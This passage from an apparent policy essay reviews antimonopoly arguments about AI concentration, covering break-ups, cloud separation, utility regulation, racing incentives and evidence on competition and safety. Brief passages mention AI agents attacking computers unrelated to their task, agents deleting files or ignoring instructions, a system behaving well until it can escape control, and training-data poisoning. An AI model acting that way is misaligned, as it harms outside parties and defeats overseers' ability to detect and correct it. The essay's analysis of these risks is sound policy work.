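But the three companies that Vipra and Korinek named as the makers of the most capable models, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, still lead today. This is close to their prediction of a few leading companies with many competitors behind them.

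Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published on 4 December 2026, that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. If he is right, the final training run is less of a barrier to entry than it looked, which supports critics of the natural-monopoly argument.

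But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and research is a fixed cost too. A developer pays for its experiments once, whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Shifting spending from the final run to experiments therefore doesn't remove the advantage of size. Other developers limit that advantage by copying or rediscovering the results, and the short lag suggests that this takes them months.

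That may change. Vipra and Korinek wrote that if models learned to improve themselves, even a little, the incumbents that invested most would gain lasting advantages. In September, Amodei warned that this had already begun.

Goldstein and Salib also discuss only the market for models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated, though they decline to predict how long that will last. Narechania and Sitaraman rest much of their case on those layers. An open-weight model still needs chips and, at scale, usually a cloud provider, which may sell a competing model. They give the example of Amazon, which in 2019 launched a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB and so competed with its developers. The small lag therefore rebuts the claim that one company will own the best model, but it does little to rebut the claim about chips and cloud computing.

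### The harms of an oligopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman expect a dominant supplier to raise prices and neglect quality. If it also sells applications, it can charge rival applications more for access, give its own products new features first, or copy a customer's idea. Investors call the area around such a company a "kill zone" and avoid funding start-ups there. Narechania and Sitaraman think this reduces innovation over time.

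Antimonopoly scholars also argue that an oligopoly would increase inequality by sending most of AI's profits to a few executives, shareholders and countries. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which this doesn't happen. In 2045, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about what American grocers make. Each makes $100 billion in profit, a small sum in a world economy of $672 trillion, and most of the gains go to other people. Goldstein and Salib present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and it wouldn't hold if companies elsewhere in the AI supply chain, such as chipmakers, captured the profits instead.

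Antimonopoly scholars argue that concentration harms democracy in two ways. If a few models answer most people's questions, their owners can influence what the public reads and discusses. The owners can also spend their wealth on lobbying, on taxes and labour law as well as on AI.

High prices have little to do with catastrophic risk, and may even reduce it. Vipra and Korinek note that a monopolist sells less than a competitive market would, which could be a benefit if the product harms other people. Political harm matters more for catastrophic risk, because companies that can block regulation can also block safety rules, and because extreme concentration of power could lead to an AI-enabled coup. The harm to national security is also relevant, because concentration can weaken resilience.

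### Resilience and single points of failure

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the AI stack lacks resilience, the ability to keep working when one part fails, because so much of it depends on so few suppliers. If a war or an earthquake closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Nvidia would have few other places to make its chips, and the cloud companies that buy them could not expand. If a cyberattack or an employee's mistake shut down a large cloud provider, every application running there would stop. The applications' owners could not quickly restart them elsewhere, because the providers' systems don't work together.

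A flawed model can do the same kind of damage without anything visibly breaking. Antimonopoly scholars imagine doctors relying on one diagnostic model during a pandemic, or an army using one model for everything from designing weapons to automated responses. An error would appear everywhere the model was used at once. Vipra and Korinek add that an attacker could plant false data in a model's training material, and every product built on that model might inherit the fault.

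Using a variety of models makes it less likely that every hospital fails at once, but more likely that some do. Suppose that any model has a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 2% chance that they all fail together. If the hospitals are split evenly between five independently built models, that chance falls to about three in a billion, but the chance that at least one model has such a flaw rises to 9.6%. On average, 2% of hospitals are affected either way.

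Five models are clearly safer if society can cope with losing one group of hospitals but not all of them. If one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control, the same figures favour a single model, which carries a 2% risk, compared with 9.6% for five. The resilience argument is therefore a strong case for several models when failures spread through dependence on a common supplier, but it favours a single model when one failure anywhere can harm everybody, as in Bostrom's urn. Variety also helps only if the models really differ, and Corrigan worries that they form a "digital monoculture".

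Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that concentration has one advantage. If the concern is bad actors, they write, the government could focus on the bottlenecks that all users depend on. It could hold cloud or model companies liable for what customers do, or require users to have licences. They add that such duties might raise barriers to entry. Concentration makes the stack fragile, but a government could enforce these duties more easily with three cloud companies than with 300.

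### The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute

Narechania and Sitaraman explain concentration mainly by the economics of the technology. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, mostly about European merger control, instead blames the strategy of the largest technology companies, which it says are using their chips, data and money to occupy the AI market before anyone else can, as they did in earlier markets. It also rejects the claim that AI must be built on such a large scale, citing research that found the industry's preference for ever larger models has no good technical justification and protects the companies that can afford them.

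The essay's main evidence is a series of deals that competition regulators let through. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had gained influence. The merger rules did not apply because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not have a 25% share of any relevant supply. Microsoft paid $650 million to hire key people from the start-up Inflection without buying the company. The essay argues that regulators should look at who controls the inputs instead of measuring current market shares, which are low in any new market.

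Later events support some of this. Amazon and Google now own a large part of Anthropic, and the big cloud companies handle much of its sales. But Anthropic has also become the leading developer, its backers have no voting rights, and it buys from several of them. These companies have secured a large share of the proceeds from AI, but not the control the essay predicts.

The institute is also sceptical of the race between the United States and China. Vipra and Korinek cite its 2023 report when they write that large technology companies influenced many aspects of that race, and they observe that the wish to stay ahead of China gives those companies another lobbying argument. Vipra and Korinek are also wary of safety standards and limits on computing power, because such rules can favour established companies whatever the intentions behind them.

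If the race is partly a story told by those who profit from it, a remedy that takes the race for granted, such as a single national project, rewards them for telling it. Racing can still do harm, because in the formal models developers cut corners when they believe a rival is close, whether or not they are right. Askell and her colleagues therefore recommended correcting exaggerated beliefs about races, which both camps could support.

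The Open Markets Institute, which published *AI in the Public Interest: Confronting the Monopoly Threat* in 2023, starts from the law of essential services. Its concern is that other businesses depend on the companies that control AI's infrastructure, as they once depended on the railroads.

These differences matter for policy. If costs make concentration unavoidable, a government should regulate the few companies that remain. If the companies' own deals produced it, stopping those deals might be enough. If the services are essential, the owners should have duties to their customers, however they came to dominate.

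### Harms to buyers and harms to strangers

Narechania and Sitaraman also think that concentration may cause some of the best-known faults of AI products, such as bias and poor privacy. One of their examples is cancer-detection software that dominates its market because its owner controls the data. The owner could charge more and spend less on accuracy, since hospitals would have no good alternative. With more competition, a product that was less biased or protected privacy better might win customers. They want competition alongside direct rules, and they don't say it is sure to fix these problems.

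Competition works best as a safeguard when buyers suffer the harm themselves and can see it. A hospital whose AI keeps missing tumours will have angry patients and lawsuits, so it has good reason to change supplier. Privacy is harder to protect this way because customers may never find out that a company has misused their data.

Their other example is a biased facial-recognition system that police use because the large AI company that owns it has no serious rivals. The people who suffer most are those the police wrongly arrest, and they never chose the software. A police force might switch to a more accurate product to avoid being sued, but that pressure would come from the courts as well as the market.

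Competition can make such harms worse. Suppose a safeguard adds $1 a month to the cost of a $20 subscription and prevents $5 of expected harm to people who are not customers. The safeguard is worth having, but it doesn't benefit subscribers, so a rival can leave it out and charge less. A monopolist could keep it without losing customers to a rival, but would have little commercial reason to do so unless it faced legal liability or damage to its reputation. Vipra and Korinek, who want utility-style regulation of the leading developers, accept this part of the case for consolidation. They write that concentration may help producers take account of accidents and malicious use because it weakens the pressure to race.

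Misuse is the clearest case where customers won't push developers toward safety, because the customer wants the harm. Loss of control is less clear. Businesses have a reason to avoid developers whose AI agents ignore instructions or delete files, so competition could reward some work on controlling AI. But the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident attacked computers unrelated to their task, and the owners of those computers could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. Customers also could not detect a system that behaved well until it was able to escape. Market pressure would remove the faults that customers notice, but might leave those that matter most for catastrophic risk.

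Goldstein and Salib make a similar distinction. They hold positions at or advise the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk. They want governments to regulate AI that could help terrorists or escape control, but they regard these as harms to society at large, which economists call externalities, and say that antimonopoly law is the wrong tool for them. Their argument is persuasive about misuse and loss of control, but less so about power concentration, where the small number of companies is itself part of the danger.

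### Critics who see no monopoly problem

Barnett's *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares competition regulators to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union investigated AI partnerships before anyone could identify significant harm to competition. He sees the partnerships as a sensible division of labour in which large companies supply money and computers and smaller ones supply ideas. Most developers also deal with several large companies, so no large company can easily shut out the others.

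Barnett adds that leading companies in digital markets often lose their position. Nokia and BlackBerry dominated mobile phones until Apple and Google displaced them, and the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. His examples show that dominance can end suddenly. But in phones, one pair of dominant companies replaced another, and Narechania and Sitaraman cite that market as one that remains uncompetitive.

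Their main answer is that lawsuits take years, and waiting for a court to act may let the dominant company grow too strong to dislodge. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge, in which governments at first know too little about a technology to regulate it confidently, and later find its owners too powerful to regulate. They also propose industry-wide rules, such as equal access, that can be justified without anyone having committed an offence. The PreCrime charge therefore applies better to investigations of particular deals than to their programme.

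In his testimony to Congress, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) argued that competition was strong at every layer of the AI industry. He cited an industry survey that listed 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the year before, and reported that 11 developers had produced models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024. He also noted that Amazon's share of the cloud market had fallen from 33% to 30%.

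These figures are good evidence of a lively market for applications. They show less about the frontier, because the developers who matched GPT-4 in 2024 were mostly catching up to a model released in March 2023. Amazon's lost share of the cloud market went partly to Microsoft and Google, so the shift doesn't ease antimonopoly writers' concerns.

Both sides of this debate count faster innovation as a gain. Chilson fears that regulation would slow it, Narechania and Sitaraman think a concentrated industry would, and Goldstein and Salib defend the present industry structure because they think it produces so much innovation. Someone who wants to pace AI development could accept any of these predictions and draw the opposite policy conclusion. They would count it against break-ups if these sped up frontier development, and in their favour if they slowed it.

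Chilson considers overregulation the real threat to competition, for much the same reasons as the critics of Amodei's testing proposal. He proposes, among other remedies, a law limiting the liability of general-purpose model developers when other people misuse their models. The law would make it easier for new companies to enter the market, but it would also remove one of the few financial reasons a developer has to care about harm to people who never bought its product.

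## Break-ups, structural separation and public-utility rules

Antimonopoly writers would deal with concentration in AI by reviving laws that governments once used on oil companies, railroads and telephone networks. They chose these laws to protect customers and smaller businesses, and they rarely ask how the laws would affect racing between frontier developers. Judging by the racing models, a remedy matters for racing if it changes the number of frontier developers, the gap between the leader and its nearest follower, or the reward for winning.

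### Break-ups

The best-known American break-ups are those of Standard Oil, which the courts split into 34 companies in 1911, and AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 after settling a government lawsuit.

In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, Von Thun and Hanley (2024) cite both precedents and propose that the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses. Their employer, the Open Markets Institute, has also called for a break-up of Google Maps and the robotaxi company Waymo, which both belong to Google's parent company.

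These proposals would separate different lines of business, but none would divide one developer's researchers and models between two new companies. The number of frontier developers would therefore stay the same, and the leader would probably keep its lead at first, but the reward for winning would shrink. If Google builds the best model, it can put that model into its search engine, browser, phones and maps at once. If it had to sell one of those businesses, it would have to compete for the contract to supply that business with Gemini.

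Courts have been reluctant to order break-ups. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and he ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to break the law, and that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

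The government sued in October 2020 and waited almost five years for a ruling that did not break up Google. Mehta's reasoning would also make it hard to break up an AI company in court, because a judge who follows it would want proof that the company had used the business in question to break the law. He is only one judge, but an earlier attempt to break up Microsoft also failed. A court ordered the company to split in two in 2000, and an appeals court threw out the order the next year. *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025) responds to Mehta's decision by calling for forward-looking competition policy for AI.

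### Why antimonopoly writers prefer rules to lawsuits

Narechania and Sitaraman also want rules that bind a whole industry in advance. They support antitrust lawsuits but think American courts have made them too hard to win, citing price-squeeze claims as one example.

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and charges a rival coding company $19 a month per user for the model that both products run on. If the rival matches the $20 price, it has $1 a month per user left to pay its staff and find customers. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint against AT&T from internet providers that rented its lines. The Court reasoned that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale, so it had no duty to leave them a profit.

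A company that sues a rival for selling below cost must also show that the rival could later recover its losses. The Supreme Court has never accepted the argument that a monopolist must share a facility that its competitors cannot do without.

Lawsuits are also slow and deal with one company at a time. The European Commission took from 2010 to 2017 to decide that Google had favoured its own shopping service, and Google's appeals lasted until September 2024. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the companies best placed to sue may hesitate, since their applications may run on the defendant's model.

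Rules written in advance can also leave gaps. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the largest online platforms from certain practices. Its drafters wrote it for search engines, app stores and social networks. Von Thun and Hanley noted in 2024 that its list of covered services left out general-purpose AI models, and that the Commission had not yet applied it to any cloud provider.

Narechania and Sitaraman are less worried about this because they think the basic structure of the AI industry is stable even though its products change quickly. So far they have been right about the cloud, where the same three companies still lead. The model layer has changed more, and a 2023 rule naming OpenAI as the dominant developer would already need rewriting.

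### Structural separation

The main precedent for structural separation is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which banned American railroads from carrying goods, other than timber, that they had produced themselves or had a stake in. By then, railroads owned coal mines and also carried coal for rival miners. A railroad could charge a rival more than its own mine paid, or send the rival's wagons late.

This kind of rule is simple to enforce because a regulator only needs to know who owns the mine and does not have to study thousands of freight bills for signs of favouritism. Congress later kept railroads out of some steamboat lines and commercial banks out of most securities business.

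For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the model and application layers above it. Cloud companies would sell computing capacity much as a power company sells electricity, and would have no models or applications of their own to favour. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other options, such as barring chip designers from investing in AI developers and barring model companies from related markets.

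Supporters of separation disagree about whether to split chip businesses from clouds. Von Thun and Hanley suggest doing so, while Narechania and Sitaraman would leave the two together for now because combining them may improve the service. The choice matters most for Google, which designs chips for its own data centres.

The most detailed plan is a draft bill in *How to Regulate the Cloud* by Ramzanali (2025), a former congressional aide. Twelve months after becoming law, the bill would bar any company that sells basic cloud services from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models. The separated companies could not share directors or staff. A company could still run data centres for its own use, and a cloud provider could still use AI to improve its operations.

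The bill sets no minimum company size, so it could reach well beyond Amazon, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX might have to choose between its computing business and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to give up the cloud services they have begun to sell.

It is less clear whether the bill would end the cloud companies' investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. The bill treats a 25% holding as control, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic would fall just short of that even if Amazon converted all its notes. But the bill defines a beneficial interest as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon has no vote, though it knows a great deal about how much computing power Anthropic plans to buy over the next decade. A court would have to decide whether that knowledge counts as a beneficial interest.

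### If Google had to sell its cloud

Google is the clearest test of a law separating cloud providers from AI businesses because it both runs a large cloud and trains frontier models. If Google kept the cloud, the draft bill would bar it from any business that uses AI models, including its search engine, so it would almost certainly sell the cloud.

Under the text, the cloud and Gemini would have different owners, directors and staff, and the new cloud company could not sell models of its own. The day after the sale, the same number of companies would be training frontier models, and the world would have no more chips.

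It is unclear how Google and the new company would divide the existing chips. Google could keep the data centres it uses for its own models. If it kept too many, developers who rent from its cloud would have less capacity available, but too few would slow Gemini down.

Separating cloud businesses from AI developers would probably give rival developers fairer access to computing. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buying computing for years from Google, whose Gemini models compete with its own. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large cloud provider had put a start-up behind its AI partner in the queue for chips. An independent cloud provider would have no reason to favour Gemini, but it might still favour its biggest customers, which would help Anthropic more than a newcomer.

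Gemini's funding is harder to predict. Google would keep the profits from search advertising, which could pay for a lot of research, but it would lose its cloud income and the sales staff who offer Gemini to businesses. The bill is meant to remove conflicts of interest, but it restricts only companies that sell cloud services, so Google could then keep its large stake in Anthropic, another frontier developer.

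Application developers would benefit sooner than new frontier developers, because frontier developers need billions of dollars of computing and a neutral cloud provider would still charge for it. Ramzanali's bill would also ban volume discounts, which favour the largest buyers, and the free credits that many start-ups use to get started. Nobody knows which ban would have the larger effect.

The number of companies developing AI models might even fall. Amazon and Microsoft would face the same choice as Google. Both train models partly to have their own to sell through their clouds, and either might stop training them once it had sold its cloud.

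The effect on the pressure to release models is the least certain, and it matters most for catastrophic risk. Google profits when Anthropic succeeds, because Anthropic rents Google's computers. If Google sold its cloud business, it would lose that income, and more of its AI earnings would depend on Gemini beating Claude. In the 2013 racing model, this resembles a rise in enmity, which makes teams take fewer precautions. Google's shares in Anthropic would soften the effect.

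Antimonopoly writers object to these ties between rivals because companies that profit from each other's success compete less fiercely. For someone who fears an AI race, that weaker competition is a reason to keep the ties.

### Equal access and regulated prices

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company own several layers of the AI stack but requires it to treat outside customers as well as it treats itself. English courts imposed a similar duty on innkeepers in the fourteenth century. The American Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" prices and to publish them, and Congress copied much of it for telephones in 1934.

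Narechania and Sitaraman would consider public-utility rules for chips, clouds and models. They regard these rules as second best to separation, because a regulator has to monitor prices and service, and customers may be afraid to complain. But they want equal-access rules even with separation, since an independent cloud provider could still overcharge some customers or refuse to serve them.

Ramzanali and Rajan concentrate on models. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding assistant,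 Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up bought the rest of the company.

The proposed rule would bar a developer from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in access, price, speed or quality, and would count the developer's own products as customers. The developer could still charge more for faster service and refuse people who might use its models for crime or create security risks. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) made this case again in May in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

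A neutrality rule would not directly add frontier developers. It would reduce the reward for building the best model, because the company that built it could not use it to push rivals out of coding, legal software and other businesses. It might also narrow that company's lead. In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly stopped xAI, a rival developer, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. The rule might have given xAI a right to the best coding model on the market, which it could have used to improve its own.

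Equal access could also make cautious releases harder. A developer may want to try a new model in its own products before selling it to everyone. If those products count as customers, a strict regulator might require the developer to offer the model to outsiders at the same time. The exception for security risks might allow a delay, but the developer would have to show that the delay was not just a way to protect its own products.

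Rate regulation cuts the financial reward for winning the AI race more directly than any other antimonopoly remedy, because a public body sets the price and allows the company a reasonable return on its investment. If a regulator lets a developer earn 10% a year on $50 billion of investment, the developer makes $5 billion a year whether it leads its rivals by a week or by two years.

Capping a developer's rate of return would not reduce rewards other than profit, such as prestige, military advantage or the chance to shape the future. It could also encourage building, because a company whose profit is a percentage of what it invests has a reason to invest more. For a developer, that could mean larger data centres and more training runs. A regulator worried about racing would have to limit the investment as well as the return.

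### Interoperability

Interoperability rules make rival systems work together so that customers can switch between them. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, American telephone companies must connect their networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switch. Before that, customers who changed companies had to get a new number and tell their contacts.

Ramzanali's bill would let cloud customers move their data out without paying a fee, and would have a federal standards agency publish a list, at least once a year, of the cloud services that must work together. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface for models, so that an application built on OpenAI's model could easily switch to Google's. They also suggest making competitors use federated learning, in which many companies improve one shared model while each keeps its own data.

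Shared learning would narrow the lead, since followers would benefit from what the leader learns from its customers. Easier switching would make any lead less profitable, because customers could leave as soon as a better model appeared. It might also bring newcomers closer to the frontier by letting them compete for customers who are now tied to other firms.

But easier switching could increase the pressure to release models quickly. A business that has spent months fitting its software to Claude will probably wait an extra three months for a new model to be safety tested, but one that can switch in an afternoon may not. Each release would then win or lose more customers, though a developer could not count on keeping the ones it won.

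The same authors recommend public options, such as a government-run cloud that competes with private ones at a set price. They also recommend cooperatives, such as a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government bodies own and run together.

### Open-source models as a remedy

Narechania and Sitaraman think it is too optimistic to expect free models to make many of these remedies unnecessary. The reasoning behind that hope is that if anyone can download a good model, no developer can charge much more than the cost of running it.

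"Open" can mean many things. Some developers publish a model's weights but attach a licence that restricts what others may do with the model. Open models also leave the chip and cloud layers as concentrated as before, and the companies that own those layers can build their own models into products that people already use. The open-source browser Firefox introduced features that larger companies copied, and it now trails Chrome, Safari and Edge.

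Their last reason is that a dominant company may release something free to strengthen its own position. Google gave away Android, and developers then wrote the apps that helped it compete with Apple. Phone buyers still have only two serious choices of operating system. Many researchers adopted PyTorch, Meta's free toolkit for building AI models, which makes their work easier for Meta to use.

Narechania and Sitaraman also thought open models might quickly fall behind closed ones. That has not happened. The best open-weight model is still only about three months behind the leading public model. Their doubts about who owns open models have held up better. The strongest American open-weight model comes from Amazon, which earns money when customers run models on its cloud.

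Open-weight models affect racing much as a strong interoperability rule would, by keeping followers close to the leader and reducing what it can charge. But nobody can recall the weights once they are released, whereas a developer that has to sell access on equal terms can still cut off a dangerous user.

### When regulators accept a single provider

Some antimonopoly writers would let one company run an essential service if the law regulated it strictly. Most homes, for example, have one water company, and few people want several sets of pipes in the street.

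Utility law also tries to prevent what lawyers call destructive competition. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe how American railroads spent heavily on competing tracks and then cut their prices until many went bankrupt or merged. This wasted money and left abandoned lines and fewer companies. Regulators can avoid this by limiting how many companies may enter a market, usually by requiring a licence or certificate.

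They also give safety and universal service as reasons for limiting entry. Airlines and nuclear power plants need licences for safety. If anyone may sell electricity, companies will compete for city customers who are cheap to serve and neglect remote farms, so regulators limit entry and require the chosen company to serve everyone.

Two antimonopoly scholars think entry limits might help at the model layer too, both for safety and to prevent costly and wasteful investment. Their position is close to that of Dziuda, who wants to limit the number of competitors because of racing.

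A regulated utility at the model layer could address much of the concern about racing within one country. As the only licensed provider, it would have no domestic rival to overtake it, and a cap on its return would leave it little to gain by rushing. It could also slow down without an antitrust exemption, because it would have no competitors to coordinate with.

Ordinary utility regulation would still leave large gaps. Regulators mostly check prices and service, so they might never ask how fast a model's abilities are growing. A duty to serve all customers pushes a company to sell, which is a bad incentive when its model can help build weapons. Foreign developers would be outside the regulator's reach. If companies expected the government to license whoever was ahead, they would also have a strong reason to race until it chose.

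In many American states, a power company must show that the public needs a new plant before building it. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to show public need before a very large training run, and refuse permission until safety work had caught up. Antimonopoly writers have not proposed this, but it would use their legal tradition to control the pace of AI.

It would also create the danger that worries critics of a single government project. Price rules limit what a company charges for its models, but they do little to stop its leaders, or the officials who supervise them, from using the strongest model themselves.

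### The cloud as a checkpoint

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest using liability or licences to keep out dangerous users, which would make cloud and model companies screen their customers. Every developer that rents computing power has to deal with a cloud company, and every customer of a closed model has to deal with its developer. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that applications could register with the model or cloud they run on, so that officials could trace dangerous ones.

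Ramzanali's bill would do part of this. Banks must verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud companies with foreign customers. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report the training of large AI models.

Ramzanali would adopt the identity checks but drop the reporting rule, after civil society groups objected that it did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. But that rule is the part of the proposal that would do most to reveal a secret attempt to build a frontier model.

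Narechania and Sitaraman concede that their proposal would create barriers to entry, which would probably be highest for small companies. A cloud company with thousands of staff can check its customers more cheaply than a new one can, and a start-up may wait weeks for a licence that an established company already holds. Customer checks and licensing therefore work against the rest of the antimonopoly programme, most of which is meant to help newcomers.

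Interoperability creates a similar conflict. If customers can easily move work between clouds, a customer that one provider refuses can try the next. It could also divide suspicious work among several providers so that none sees the whole. Providers would have to share information about customers to prevent this, which raises the privacy and collusion problems that competition lawyers usually want to avoid.

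The checkpoint also misses the largest developers when they use their own machines. Google, for example, does not have to identify itself to use its own data centre. If separation led more developers to build private data centres, which Ramzanali's bill exempts, fewer frontier training runs would pass through a checkpoint.

### Racing, capital and capture

People who fear racing can object that these remedies strengthen followers by giving them cheaper computing, shared data and easier access to customers. That would shrink the leader's lead, and in the 2013 model a smaller lead leaves the leader less room for precautions. Narechania and Sitaraman do not try to resolve this objection.

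Supporters' best reply is that these measures also make winning the race less valuable. A developer that cannot turn a three-month lead into control of coding, search and office software gives up less by waiting three months.

Price caps and limits on lines of business reduce the reward but do little to close the gap, while federated learning and data sharing close it directly. A supporter of consolidation could reasonably accept the first two remedies and oppose the other two.

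Another objection is that separation would leave developers short of money. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing and chips, provided 73% of the new investment that OpenAI announced in 2026. Google and Nvidia provided more than three-quarters of the private investment Anthropic received when it went public. A law that barred both cloud and chip companies from investing in developers would block most of this funding.

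Ramzanali replies that selling off a cloud business may make shareholders richer. Investors often value a company with several businesses at less than the sum of its parts, and some customers avoid a cloud owned by a competitor. This argument addresses the seller's losses, but not the funding that OpenAI and Anthropic would lose. Other investors might provide it, though perhaps at a lower valuation.

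A shortage of money would hurt some AI developers more than others, though people who want AI to slow down might welcome it. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside investors. A ban on supplier investment could therefore weaken two of the three leading developers and leave Google further ahead. Allowing small, non-voting stakes would avoid much of this but would keep some of the conflicts that separation was meant to end.

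The last objection is that the regulated companies may come to control their regulator. In 1935 Congress put trucking under the commission that supervised railroads, and for decades the commission's licences protected established trucking companies from newcomers. An AI regulator would depend on a few companies for its technical knowledge, and its staff might hope to work for them.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that an agency takes public comments and responds to elections, while judges do neither. They also prefer rules that leave officials little discretion. Officials who want to please a cloud company can overlook an unfair price more easily than its ownership of a model developer.

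The history of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike, supports that preference. American regulators have adopted and repealed it as administrations changed, and an appeals court struck down its legal basis in 2025. Ownership changes are harder to reverse, but not permanent. AT&T's former local companies bought one another, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T. Von Thun and Hanley would therefore combine break-ups with a ban on putting the pieces back together.

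## Evidence on whether competition makes firms less safe

People who worry about an AI race expect companies with close rivals to cut corners, while antimonopoly writers expect a company without rivals to let quality slip. Economists have tested both ideas in other industries, where they can count deaths, bank failures and rigged tests. The evidence about AI companies is much thinner and consists mostly of single episodes.

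### Vehicle emissions tests

In New York State, state-licensed private garages test cars' emissions systems. Drivers want to pass because they have to pay for repairs if they fail. The state fixes the price of the test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyses 28 million of these tests, which 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010.

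Each extra rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 93% of cars pass anyway, so this amounts to passing one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Controlling for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood raised the estimate slightly, to 0.09 points.

Garages in crowded areas might differ from others in ways besides competition, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments. These stations have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners rarely change garages.

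Garages gain from leniency because it helps them keep customers. Drivers whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return the next year, and the repair work a garage loses when they leave is worth far more than the test fee. Garages in their first year were the most lenient, since they had few regular customers and might not survive without more.

Each rival has a small effect on cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. The average New York garage had 1.6 rivals within two blocks, so these rivals would explain only a small part of cheating on that scale, although garages further away compete too.

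These garages are more like the companies that would test AI models than the companies that build them. Under Amodei's June proposal, qualified third parties would test powerful models before release. If developers could choose among competing testers, a strict tester could lose business just as a strict garage does. A regulator could prevent this by assigning testers to developers.

### Banks

Bank failures are rare, and they hurt people who had no say in the bank's decisions. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that competition makes them more likely by leaving banks with less to lose.

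Suppose a risky loan has a 90% chance of earning a bank $20 million and a 10% chance of ruining it. If the bank's future profits are worth $300 million, the loan earns $18 million on average but costs $30 million in expected future profits, so a sensible owner refuses it. If new rivals cut those future profits to $100 million, the expected cost falls to $10 million and the loan becomes worth making. Keeley tested this idea with data on 85 large American banking companies from 1970 to 1986, and found that those with more market power held more capital and took less risk.

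American states once barred banks from other states, and they lifted these bans at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) used this timing, and each bank's distance from the states whose banks could now enter, to measure the competitive pressure on 446 banking companies. When a bank moved from low to high competition, its share price became about 50% more volatile, and its expected losses on its worst trading days rose by about as much. The same researchers found in *Competition and Bank Opacity* (2016) that competition also made banks' accounts more honest.

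The bank study closest to the choice between a few AI developers and fewer is *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018), which uses nineteenth-century data. It compares towns with populations just above and just below 6,000, most of which had only one or two banks. Founders of a new national bank had to raise twice as much capital in towns above that size, but existing banks did not have to raise more when their town passed it.

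Existing banks in the towns with the higher barrier to entry were about five percentage points less likely to fail over the next ten years. The average failure rate was only 4%, so the effect is large, but the estimate is probably rough. But these banks' lending also grew 13 to 15 percentage points less, and their towns produced less farm output per person.

Existing banks lent more cautiously even where the number of banks did not change, apparently because they worried less about new competitors. If AI developers behaved the same way, a limit on entry might make them more careful even without mergers.

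John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò disagreed with Keeley, arguing that competition lowers the interest rates on loans, so borrowers take fewer risks and banks are safer. *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2006) tested this idea with about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialised countries. In both groups, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail.

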